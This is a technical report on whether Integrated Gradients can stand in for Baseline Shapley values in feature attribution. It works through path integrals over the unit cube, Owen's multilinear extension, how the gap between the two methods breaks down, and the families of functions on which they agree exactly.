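# Whether the straight line in Integrated Gradients can stand in cheaply for the Shapley value's feature orderings

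## The two methods and the question

Integrated Gradients (IG) and the Shapley value are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both compare the model's output at the input of interest with its output at a neutral reference input, and divide the difference among the input's features, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed IG for neural networks.

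The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because it averages over every order in which one could switch the features on, and the number of orders grows factorially with the number of features. Integrated Gradients (IG) moves all the features at once along one straight line, and a few dozen evaluations of the model are often enough. Because the two methods are related, one might run IG and read its results as Shapley values. How far that is legitimate depends on the model and on what one wants from a substitute.

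### Attributions, baselines and slopes

An attribution is the share of a model's change in output that a method credits to one input feature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the attributions show how much a particular applicant's income, age or debt raised or lowered that applicant's score.

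Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Crediting a neural network's input features requires a similar comparison, but a feature usually can't be left out, because a network built for 10,000 pixels needs 10,000 numbers every time. So the user picks a baseline, a reference input whose values stand for "feature absent". For object recognition, the usual choice is a black image. For text, it is a row of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word. The explained input is the one whose prediction needs explaining.

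The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of the model f = x₁x₂ at the explained input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), both IG and the Shapley value give each feature one half. From the baseline (1, 0), both give the second feature all the credit, because it is the only one that changes. Both results are correct, but they measure the change in f from different starting points, so a comparison of two attribution methods is fair only if both use the same baseline.

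IG also needs partial derivatives. The partial derivative of the output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 at every point. For a curved function, it varies from point to point. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives at one point.

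People who debug linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction, and Sundararajan and colleagues regard the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network. But the slope at a single point can be badly misleading. Their example is a network with one feature, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At the explained input x = 2 the slope is zero, so slope times value gives x no credit, even though x is responsible for the entire rise. IG avoids this by accumulating the slopes from the baseline to the input.

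### The Shapley value

An ordering is a sequence in which the features are switched, one at a time, from their baseline values to their explained values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched, taken over all orderings. With n features there are n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

The Shapley value averages over orderings because a feature's effect depends on which other features are already switched on. A coalition is a set of features at their explained values, with all the others at the baseline. A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in output when that feature joins. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. All orderings count equally because there is no reason to favor any one of them.

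Within one ordering, each step begins where the last one ended, so the changes add up to the output at the explained input minus the output at the baseline. The features' average changes across orderings therefore add up to the same total. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory.

An equivalent definition skips the orderings and sums over coalitions. Write v(S) for the model's output when the features in S have their explained values and the rest are at the baseline, and write s for the number of features in S. Then the Shapley value of feature i is

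φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The weight is a matter of counting. Feature i joins exactly the coalition S whenever the members of S come first, in any of their s! arrangements, then i, then the remaining n − s − 1 features in any arrangement. With three features, the empty coalition gets weight 1/3, the two one-feature coalitions get 1/6 each and the two-feature coalition gets 1/3. Every size of coalition thus carries the same total weight, here a third, and the same is true for any number of features.

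The second form has fewer terms, but it is still long. Ten features have 3,628,800 orderings and 1,024 coalitions. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) gives the number of orderings as about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰.

Versions of the Shapley value differ in how they treat absent features. Some average over many baselines, or over the data points that match the coalition's values. IG uses a single fixed baseline, so the version to compare it with is Baseline Shapley, named by Sundararajan and Najmi, which also uses one. In this report, "the Shapley value" means Baseline Shapley unless another version is named.

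### Integrated Gradients

IG changes all the features together, along a straight line from the baseline to the input being explained, so it has no orderings. When one feature has covered a tenth of its change, so has every other. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the points on the line are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.

At each point on the line one takes the partial derivative for feature i. The attribution is the average of those slopes over the whole line, times the distance that the feature travelled:

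IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Here x is the explained input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input. IG also satisfies completeness, meaning that its attributions sum to the change in output from x′ to x. Over a very short stretch of the line, the change in output is the sum, over the features, of the slope for each feature times that feature's movement. Adding these changes along the whole line gives the total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path.

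The argument applies only to functions that have slopes to add up. Neural networks qualify because they are continuous and have kinks only at isolated places. A decision tree's output moves in jumps, so the straight line is not an option for tree models. For this reason, *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) recommends the Shapley value as the more generally applicable method.

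In practice nobody solves the integral exactly. One cuts the line into m equal steps, computes the gradient at the end of each step and takes the mean:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to m

A single gradient computation gives the slopes for all the features at once, so the number of steps need not grow with the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. If the attributions do not add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, there were too few steps. Google Cloud, which offers IG in a commercial explanation service, advises users to start with about 50 steps and increase the number until the total is close enough.

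### One function, worked both ways

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (5, 1) as the input to explain. The output rises from 0 to 6³ = 216, and each method divides this increase between the two features.

The Shapley value has only two orderings here. If x₁ goes first, the output rises from 0 to 5³ = 125, and x₂ then adds the remaining 91. If x₂ goes first, it adds 1, and x₁ adds 215.

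| | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 125 | 91 | 216 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 215 | 1 | 216 |
| Shapley value (average of the two) | 170 | 46 | 216 |
| Integrated Gradients | 180 | 36 | 216 |

For IG, the partial derivative with respect to either feature is 3(x₁ + x₂)². At fraction α of the way along the line, the features are 5α and α, so their sum is 6α and the partial derivative is 3 × 36α² = 108α². The average of 108α² between 0 and 1 is 36. Feature x₁ changes by 5, so its attribution is 5 × 36 = 180, and x₂ changes by 1, so its attribution is 36.

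The two answers differ by 10 on a smooth function of two variables. IG splits the credit 5 to 1, in proportion to how far each feature moved, because the model responds only to the sum and the two slopes are equal everywhere. The Shapley split is closer to 3.7 to 1. Much of x₂'s share comes from the ordering in which x₂ is changed second, when x₁ is already at 5 and the curve is steep. Sundararajan and Najmi think the IG result looks a bit more principled here, so even in this small case it is not obvious that the gap is an error in IG.

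Using more steps will not close the gap. With 50 steps, the sum above gives 185.4 and 37.1, a total of 222.5, which is 3% too high. With 300 steps, the total falls to 217.1. As the number of steps grows, the attributions approach 180 and 36, not 170 and 46.

### What it would mean to stand in

The idea that IG can reach the Shapley value's result with less computation is not new. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, call IG's line a "shortcut" compared with the many routes that the Shapley value takes from the baseline to the explained input. They see the efficiency of a single route as a clear advantage, but warn that it may give inaccurate attributions for individual features even though the total is right. This treats the Shapley value as the truth and IG as an estimate of it. But Sundararajan and colleagues, who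 invented IG, noted in 2017 that averaging over orderings gives different attributions from theirs, and thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

Software documentation tends to treat IG as a shortcut to the Shapley value. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* presents IG as an efficient method with the same axiomatic properties as the Shapley value. An axiom in this field is a rule that any reasonable attribution should obey. Both methods obey the four standard Shapley axioms, including completeness. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when features can vary continuously, infinitely many methods obey those four, so two methods can satisfy them all and still give different attributions. The documentation of SHAP, a software library for Shapley-based explanations, is more careful and describes IG's values as "a bit different from SHAP values".

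"Stand in" could mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the most demanding sense, IG can stand in for the Shapley value only if it gives the same numbers. This matters when somebody uses the attributions as quantities, as an insurer might when dividing a premium among the items on a customer's credit record. The two methods give different numbers for the cube of a sum, so they don't agree in general, and the open question is for which functions they do.

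A weaker requirement is that both methods rank the features the same way. Liu and colleagues argue that people typically care more about the relative contributions of features than the absolute ones. When they test their own method against the Shapley value, they use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures agreement in rank and ignores the sizes of the contributions. On the cube, IG meets this requirement because both methods rank x₁ first, but this is a weak test because there are only two features and one is so dominant.

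The remaining possibility is that IG is an approximation in the ordinary sense, with a known error that is small enough to accept in exchange for less computation. Most users seem to have this in mind. In *Improve explanations for AutoML image classification*, Google Cloud tells customers that its methods approximate Shapley values, which take too much computation to calculate exactly, and that more integral steps or more paths will bring the results closer to the exact values. This is correct for sampled orderings, because the average over a random sample of them converges on the Shapley value as the sample grows. It is correct for IG only if "exact values" means IG's own integral, as the 180 and 36 above show.

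The gap of 10 is less than 5% of the total of 216, but more than a fifth of x₂'s Shapley share. It is known here only because the Shapley value took just four evaluations of a simple formula. On a large network, the Shapley value isn't available for comparison, so a user would need either a guarantee based on the form of the model or an error estimate that takes less computation than the Shapley value itself. The usual check on IG, that the attributions add up to the right total, cannot detect the gap, since 180 + 36 and 170 + 46 both equal 216.

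## What the straight line puts in place of the orderings

Treating the Shapley value as the same type of calculation as IG helps show where the gap on the cube of a sum comes from. Both add up slopes along routes from the baseline to the explained input, but IG uses one route, while the Shapley value averages the results over n! routes.

### Unit-cube coordinates

Features come in different units, so it is convenient to measure each one by how much of its change it has completed. Let zᵢ be 0 when feature i has its baseline value, 1 when it has its explained value, and 0.3 when it is 30% of the way. In these unit-cube coordinates the model becomes

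g(z) = f( x′ + z(x − x′) )

where each feature has its own z. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, make this change before they compare the two methods, because it puts everything on one map. The inputs between the baseline and the explained input fill a cube with n dimensions, which for two features is just a square. The baseline is the corner (0, …, 0) and the explained input is the corner (1, …, 1). Every corner has some features at 1 and the rest at 0, so the corners are the coalitions, all 2ⁿ of them. IG's line is the main diagonal, the set of points (t, …, t) for t from 0 to 1.

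The formula for IG gets shorter too. By the chain rule, the slope of g in zᵢ is the slope of f in xᵢ times the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the distance no longer needs a factor of its own:

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zᵢ (t, …, t) dt

As Hama and colleagues note, the Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs at the corners. Any other function with the same corner values would give the same Shapley values, however it behaves between the corners. IG depends on the slopes along the diagonal, which meets only two corners. The two methods therefore use almost entirely separate information about the model, and any agreement between them has to come from some regularity that relates the model's behavior inside the cube to its outputs at the corners.

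In the running example, x₁ goes from 0 to 5 and x₂ from 0 to 1, so g(z₁, z₂) = (5z₁ + z₂)³. The four corner values are 0 at (0, 0), 125 at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and 216 at (1, 1).

### Orderings as routes along the edges

In a square with z₁ running to the right and z₂ running up, the baseline is at the bottom left and the explained input is at the top right. If x₁ changes first, the route follows the bottom edge and then goes up the right edge. If x₂ changes first, the route goes up the left edge and then follows the top edge. IG follows the diagonal from the baseline to the input.

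Only x₁ changes along the bottom edge, so adding up the slope in z₁ along that edge gives the whole change in output between its two ends. That change is 125, x₁'s marginal contribution when it goes first, and x₂ gets nothing. The top edge gives x₁'s marginal contribution when it goes second, which is 215. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two contributions, and that of x₂ is the average over the two vertical edges, which give 1 and 91.

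The same holds in any number of dimensions. An ordering of n features is a route of n legs along the edges of the cube, one leg per feature, and the slopes along a leg add up to one marginal contribution. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, define the method, which they call by its economics name, Shapley-Shubik, as the average of n! path methods that follow the cube's edges. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, explain why people don't notice the integrals when computing a Shapley value. On a leg where only one feature changes, the integral is just the output at the end minus the output at the start.

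This makes the comparison with IG much more direct. Both are path methods or averages of path methods, applied to the same function, and they differ only in which paths they use.

A single edge route can give unequal credit to features that play identical roles. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the explained input (1, 1), x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 7 if x₁ goes first. The Shapley value averages this with the opposite ordering, so each feature gets 4. IG also gives each feature 4, but from one route, because the two features stay equal along the diagonal. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. The line therefore replaces an average over unfair routes with a single route that treats such features equally. This does not imply that the two methods divide credit in the same way when the features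 are not interchangeable.

Which path is straight also depends on how the features are recorded. Suppose a data set stores the square root of x₁, and the model squares it first. The predictions are the same, but halfway along the new line the square root has covered half its range, so x₁ has covered only a quarter. In the old coordinates, the route bends away from the diagonal, and IG now gives 192.5 to x₁ and 23.5 to x₂ instead of 180 and 36. The Shapley values are still 170 and 46, because the corners have not moved. Ward and colleagues count it as an advantage of the edge routes that no nonlinear rescaling of a feature can change the result. A linear change of units, such as dollars to euros, doesn't affect either method's results.

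### Why the total is right on every route

The argument for IG's completeness adds up slope times movement over short stretches of the line, and the line does not have to be straight. Completeness therefore holds for every route from the baseline to the explained input, and for any average of such routes.

If the slopes are all taken at a single point, the contributions need not add up to the total change. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. But multiplying each variable's change by its slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Following a route gives the correct total because each small change is multiplied by the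 slope at the point the variables have reached.

The split between the features depends on the route. Ward and colleagues describe a route called serial cost sharing, in which every feature advances at the same rate, in its own units, and stops at its final value. In the running example, both features rise together from 0 to 1, where the output is 8, and the method gives each of them 4. Then x₁ rises alone to 5, and the method gives it the remaining 208. The result is 212 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which add up to 216, as with all the other routes.

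How much the split can vary between routes depends on the interaction between the features, which is how much the slope in one feature changes as another moves. The mixed second derivative ∂²g/∂z₁∂z₂ measures this, and in the running example it equals 30(5z₁ + z₂). Ward and colleagues compare routes using Stokes's theorem, which implies that the credit to x₁ on two routes differs by the interaction added up over the area between them. Over the whole square the interaction adds up to 90, the difference between x₁'s credit along the top edge (215) and along the bottom edge (125). Any route that never turns back must give x₁ a credit between 125 and 215.

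The diagonal cuts the square into two triangles, with 55 of the interaction's 90 below it and 35 above. IG therefore gives x₁ an attribution of 125 + 55 = 180, while the Shapley value includes half of the interaction and gives 125 + 45 = 170. The amounts in the triangles differ because the interaction is stronger toward the bottom right, where x₁, the feature with the larger effect, is nearly at its explained value. If the interaction were the same everywhere, both triangles would contain the same amount and the two methods would agree.

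With more features, there are more surfaces between the routes and the geometry gets hard to follow. A formula from game theory makes the general case easier to understand, because it also expresses the Shapley value as an integral along the diagonal.

### Owen's formula

One can derive it by thinking of the features as guests who arrive at random times.

1. Give every feature an arrival time, drawn independently and evenly from the interval between 0 and 1, and switch the features on in order of arrival. No order is more likely than any other, so the expected change in output at feature i's arrival is its Shapley value.
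2. Suppose that feature i arrives at time t. Each of the other features is already present if its own arrival time is below t, which has probability t. The arrival times are independent, so the coalition that feature i joins is the result of n − 1 separate tosses of a biased coin that lands "present" with probability t.
3. Every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely for feature i, so average over t.

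The result is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ E[ v(Sₜ ∪ {i}) − v(Sₜ) ] dt

where Sₜ is the random coalition at level t, E is the average over the coin tosses, and v(S) is, as before, the model's output at the corner for coalition S. In words, the Shapley value of a feature is its expected marginal contribution when every other feature is present independently with probability t, averaged over all t.

This agrees with the factorial weights in the sum over coalitions. A given coalition of s features appears with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, so its total weight is the integral of this probability from 0 to 1. For s = 0 the integral is 1/n. *A Shapley Value Estimation Speedup for Efficient Explainable Quantum AI* (2024) uses integration by parts to derive each later integral from the previous one. In the notation used here, going from s − 1 to s multiplies the weight by s/(n − s). With three features, the weights for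 coalitions of zero, one and two features are 1/3, 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and 1/6 × 2 = 1/3.

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, connected this way of computing the value to the cube. The multilinear extension of a game is a function on the whole cube that equals v at the corners and is linear in each variable when the others are fixed. Written out, it is

M(z) = Σ v(S) × ∏ zⱼ (for j in S) × ∏ (1 − zⱼ) (for j not in S)

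with the sum running over all coalitions. There is only one such function. As *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains, the 2ⁿ products in the formula form a basis for the multilinear polynomials, so the corner values fix all the coefficients. M(z) also has a simple meaning: it is the expected output when each feature j is switched on with probability zⱼ.

Since M is linear in zᵢ, its slope in that direction is the same all the way across the cube, and equals M with feature i on minus M with feature i off. At the point (t, …, t) that difference is the expected marginal contribution inside the integral above. So

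φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂zᵢ (t, …, t) dt

This is the IG formula with M in place of g, so running IG on the multilinear extension instead of the model gives the Shapley value. The two methods therefore differ in the paths they take through the model or, equivalently, in the functions whose gradients they integrate along the straight line.

For the running example, the extension is M = 125z₁ + z₂ + 90z₁z₂, where 90 is again the interaction over the whole square. On the diagonal, its slope in z₁ is 125 + 90t, which averages 170, and its slope in z₂ is 1 + 90t, which averages 46.

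### The average input and the average output

In Owen's formula for the Shapley value, a random coalition at level t includes each feature with probability t. Written as a corner of the cube, the coalition has a 1 for each included feature and a 0 for each of the others, so the average corner is (t, …, t), which is the point on IG's line. IG therefore evaluates the model at the average of the corners, whereas the Shapley value averages the model over the corners themselves.

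With a photograph and a black baseline, a random coalition at t = 0.5 is a copy of the photograph in which each pixel is independently kept or blacked out with equal probability. These copies look like the photograph behind heavy static. Their average is the whole photograph at half brightness, which is the only image IG feeds to the network at t = 0.5. The network may well respond differently to this dim photograph than it does, on average, to the speckled copies.

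The model's output and the extension's value can be far apart at the same point. At the center of the square in the running example, the model's output is (2.5 + 0.5)³ = 27. The extension's value there is the average output at the four corners, each with probability one quarter, which is (0 + 125 + 1 + 216)/4 = 85.5. Both functions go from 0 to 216 along the diagonal, but the model rises mostly near the end and the extension rises much more evenly. The methods use slopes rather than outputs, so the gap between 27 and 85.5 isn't the gap between the attributions, but both gaps come from the same difference between the two functions.

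The substitution is easiest to see in code. Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, turned Owen's formula into a program. An outer loop raises the probability from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step the program tosses the biased coins, builds the resulting coalition, and records how much the output changes when it adds each feature. In their experiments they drew two coalitions per step. A program for IG has the same outer loop, but instead of tossing coins it computes one gradient per step, at the average of all the coalitions that Okhrati and Lipani's program might have drawn.

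Replacing the orderings with the straight line would be harmless if a random coalition always gave nearly the same output as the average input. Something like this happens in games with very many small players whose payoff depends smoothly on a few totals. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) describes a player's value in such games as the expected marginal contribution to a "perfect sample" of all the players, and the diagonal formula then gives the Shapley value almost exactly. With only two features, or even ten, a random coalition is far from a perfect sample.

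### The gap in two steps

At each level t, IG differs from Owen's formula in two ways. IG changes feature i by a tiny amount instead of switching it from 0 to 1, and it sets all the other features partly on instead of setting each one fully on or fully off. We can change these one at a time to see how much each one matters.

The jump Jᵢ is the output with feature i fully on minus the output with it fully off, with the other features held fixed at any levels. Two changes turn IG into the Shapley value. The first replaces the slope at (t, …, t) with the jump, keeping the other features at t. The second replaces the other features' common level t with random coalitions and takes the average jump.

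In the running example, the slope for x₁ on the diagonal is 540t², which averages 180. The jump from switching x₁ on with x₂ held at level t is (5 + t)³ − t³ = 125 + 75t + 15t², which averages 167.5. If x₂ is instead fully on with probability t and off otherwise, the expected jump is 125(1 − t) + 215t, which averages 170. For x₂, the slope is 108t², which averages 36. The jump with x₁ held at level t is (5t + 1)³ − (5t)³ = 1 + 15t + 75t², which averages 33.5, and the expected jump with x₁ either on or off averages 46.

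| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients: small movement, others partly on | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| Full jump, others partly on | 167.5 | 33.5 | 201 |
| Shapley value: full jump, others on or off | 170 | 46 | 216 |

The intermediate figures sum to 201, not 216, so they are not attributions. In this row, x₁ jumps from (0, t) to (1, t) while x₂ jumps from (t, 0) to (t, 1), and these jumps across the square don't connect to form routes. The row is included only to show where the gap comes from.

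For x₁, most of the change comes from replacing the slope by the jump, which subtracts 12.5, while switching to coalitions adds back 2.5. For x₂, the jump subtracts 2.5 and the coalitions add 12.5. Feature x₁ moves five times as far as x₂, so the slope changes a great deal over its full jump, and it matters that IG samples that slope at only one place for each t. The slope in x₂ barely changes as x₂ moves, but the jump in x₂ changes the function by 1 when x₁ is off and by 91 when x₁ is on. The result for x₂ therefore depends heavily on whether x₁ is half on or has an even chance of being fully on.

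With two features, the first step can be pictured on a square. IG averages x₁'s slope over the diagonal. The full jump in x₁ with x₂ at level t, averaged over t, equals the average of that slope over the whole square. The Shapley value is the slope's average over the bottom and top edges. The first step makes a difference only when a feature's slope depends on both its own level and the other features. If x₁'s slope depended only on x₁, the diagonal would pass through every value of x₁ once and give the same average as the square.

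One could also make the changes in the opposite order, putting the other features into random coalitions before turning the slope into a jump. The intermediate figures are then 182.5 and 48.5, which sum to 231 instead of 201. Each change has the same size in either order in this example, but in general the sizes can depend on the order. How the gap is split into two parts is therefore partly a matter of convention, although the total gap is the same either way.

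### The size of the coalition step

The effect of replacing partly-on features by coalitions has a useful approximation. Expand the jump Jᵢ around the average point, where all the other features are at t. In a random coalition each of them deviates from t, upward to 1 or downward to 0. The deviations average zero, so the first-order terms vanish. The coin tosses are independent, so the terms that involve two different features vanish as well. The average squared deviation of a coin with probability t is t(1 − t), which leaves, to second order,

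E[ Jᵢ(Sₜ) ] − Jᵢ(t, …, t) ≈ ½ t(1 − t) × Σ ∂²Jᵢ/∂zⱼ²

where the sum runs over the other features j, and the second derivatives are those at the average point. Only curvature counts. If the jump is a straight-line function of each of the other features, a half-on feature is as good as an even chance of a fully-on one.

For x₁ in the running example, the jump is 125 + 75z₂ + 15z₂², with second derivative 30. The correction is 15t(1 − t), which averages 2.5 because t(1 − t) averages 1/6. For x₂, the second derivative is 150 and the correction averages 12.5. Both values match the table exactly.

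The factor t(1 − t) is zero at both ends of the line and largest in the middle. At t = 0 all the other features are off and at t = 1 they are all on, so each end has only one possible coalition and nothing to average. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the same fact when they estimate Shapley values from Owen's formula. They compute the two endpoints exactly and distribute their random coalitions over the levels of t in between in proportion to t(1 − t).

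The match in the running example is exact because there are only two features. In that case, the second-order term averaged over the line is exact for any smooth model, since the errors at different levels cancel. This no longer holds with three features. Take f = x₁x₂²x₃² at the explained input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. IG gives x₁ one fifth, since its slope on the diagonal is t⁴. The Shapley value gives it one third, since the output stays at zero until all three features are on. The model is linear in x₁, so its slope and its jump are the same, and the whole gap of 0.133 comes from the coalition step. The approximation gives 0.1, or three quarters of the gap. The higher-order terms it drops can matter because the deviations are not small. A feature at level 0.5 is always half the width of the cube away from where a coalition would put it.

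The correction works even worse on many real networks. A network made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero within each piece and don't exist where the pieces meet. Evaluating the correction at a few dozen points on the line would almost certainly give zero, even for a network where the two methods give very different results.

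## Functions on which the two agree exactly

IG and the Shapley value differ by 10 on the cube of a sum at the input (5, 1), but they agree exactly on many other functions. On some of these, they agree for every baseline and every input. A user whose model is of this kind can run IG and read the results as Shapley values.

Both methods are linear, meaning that a feature's attribution for a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of its attributions for those functions. If the two methods agree on a set of functions, they therefore agree on every weighted sum of them, which makes it easier to find functions on which they agree.

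### Sums of one-variable functions

The easiest case is a model whose features do not interact, so that f = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). An example is x₁³ + exp(x₂), with (0, 0) as the baseline and (5, 1) as the explained input. The slope in x₁ is 3x₁² whatever the value of x₂, so every route that takes x₁ from 0 to 5 gives it 125. Likewise, x₂ always gets e − 1, or about 1.72. The straight line and all the orderings therefore give the same result.

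Sun and Sundararajan show that, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions fᵢ(xᵢ), all methods give the same attributions if they are linear and complete and give no credit to a feature that a function does not use. On the piece fᵢ(xᵢ), every other feature gets zero, so by completeness feature i gets the whole change, fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). By linearity, adding up the attributions for the pieces gives those for the model.

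Feng and colleagues point out that this covers linear regression and, if the curves are smooth enough, generalized additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add the curves. Agreement is of little use in these cases, since one can read each feature's contribution directly off its own curve.

### Two-feature products

The route starts to matter once the model contains a product. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), whichever feature moves second gets all the credit. Ward and colleagues proved that IG and the Shapley value still agree on any function of the form

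f = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ mᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

where the mᵢⱼ are fixed numbers. The interaction between two features is then the same everywhere, so with only two features the two orderings miss IG's result by the same amount in opposite directions.

For more than two features, Ward and colleagues pair each ordering with its reverse. They fill the gap between an ordering's edge route and the diagonal with a strip of triangles. The reverse ordering produces the same triangles facing the other way, so the two deviations from IG cancel. Every ordering has a reverse, so the average over all n! orderings equals IG.

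In unit-cube coordinates, an ordering assigns all the credit for the term zᵢzⱼ to whichever of the two features comes second. Reversing the ordering swaps which feature comes second, so the average of the two orderings gives each feature half the credit, as the diagonal does. One ordering and its reverse are therefore enough to compute the Shapley value of such a model. For x₁x₂ + 3x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives the features credits of 0, 1 and 3, and the reverse gives them 1, 3 and 0. The average is 0.5, 2 and 1.5, which is also IG's result.

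Integrated Gradients (IG) and the Shapley value also agree on three-feature products, so Ward and colleagues are too narrow in describing the equivalence beyond separable functions as "limited to those built with two-feature products". For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), IG gives each feature a third. The Shapley value does too, because the last feature to move gets everything and each feature comes last in two of the six orderings. Ward and colleagues' pairing argument does not cover this case, because the ordering 1, 2, 3 and its reverse average to ½, 0 and ½.

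### All multilinear functions

Nine years earlier, Sun and Sundararajan had proved the more general result that IG and the Shapley value agree on every sum of a multilinear function and one-variable functions. A multilinear function can multiply any number of features together, as long as no feature appears twice in the same product.

By Owen's formula, IG applied to the multilinear extension of a model yields the Shapley value. A multilinear model stays multilinear in unit-cube coordinates, and only one multilinear function has the right corner values, so the model is its own extension. IG on the model therefore yields the Shapley value too. The one-variable functions can then be added by linearity.

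For the product x₁x₂x₃, with any baseline x′, Sun and Sundararajan work out the attribution that both methods give to x₁:

(x₁ − x′₁) × (2x′₂x′₃ + 2x₂x₃ + x′₂x₃ + x₂x′₃) / 6

The weights 2/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 1/6 are the Shapley weights for three features. For the firm that buys a good abroad, the formula attributes 8.6 to the amount bought, 62.3 to the foreign price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to the rise of 86.

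Multilinear formulas are common in business accounts. Sun and Sundararajan mention an advertiser's spending, which is the number of clicks times the average cost per click. They also mention a website's expected sales, which are calculated by multiplying the probabilities that a visitor follows each link on a route through the site, then adding up these products over all routes. For a single product of n variables, their algorithm computes an attribution in about n² operations instead of going through 2ⁿ coalitions.

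They also found that, on a multilinear function, every path method that moves each feature in only one direction gives the same result as some weighted average of orderings. For example, following the curve x₂ = x₁² from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on the function x₁x₂ gives x₁ a third of the credit and x₂ two thirds. The same split comes from giving a weight of one third to the ordering in which x₁ comes second and two thirds to the other. The straight line matches equal weights, which give the Shapley value.

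### What agreement everywhere requires

Sun and Sundararajan proved that the only smooth functions on which IG and the Shapley value agree for every baseline and every explained input are sums of a multilinear function and one-variable functions.

With two features, agreement means that, for every rectangle, the interaction adds up to the same amount on both sides of the diagonal. If a rectangle is cut into quarters, its diagonal runs through the lower left and upper right quarters and, by assumption, splits the interaction in each evenly. The upper left and lower right quarters must therefore contain equal amounts of interaction. Applying this to a chain of ever smaller rectangles shows that the interaction is equal at any two points where one lies below and to the right of the other. Any two points in the plane have some third point below and to the right of both, so the interaction is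 the same everywhere. With more than two features, the same argument applies to each pair while the rest are held fixed.

This leads to a simple test, which is to differentiate the function twice with respect to one feature and once with respect to another. The two methods agree at every input exactly when the result is zero everywhere for every ordered pair of features. For (x₁ + x₂)³ the result is 6, so the methods must disagree at some inputs, such as (5, 1). A function that fails the test can still have inputs where the methods agree, such as (1, 1) for this function.

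### Products of one shared function

Hama and colleagues found a large family of functions on which IG and the Shapley value agree. In unit-cube coordinates, each function is the product of h(zⱼ) over the features j in a set u, where u can be any set of features and h any differentiable function of one variable.

The proof needs only the Shapley axioms and one integral. Write k for the number of features in u.

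1. The features outside u have no effect, so their Shapley values are zero.
2. The features inside u are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are equal.
3. By completeness these values add up to h(1)ᵏ − h(0)ᵏ, so each one is ( h(1)ᵏ − h(0)ᵏ ) / k.
4. On the diagonal, the slope for a feature in u is h′(t) h(t)ᵏ⁻¹. This is the derivative of h(t)ᵏ/k, so its integral from 0 to 1 is the same number.

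By linearity, the two methods also agree on sums of such products, where each product can have its own set of features and its own h. One of their examples is z₁z₂ + exp(z₁)exp(z₂) + cos(z₁)cos(z₂). The function h may also have kinks if it is continuous and piecewise linear.

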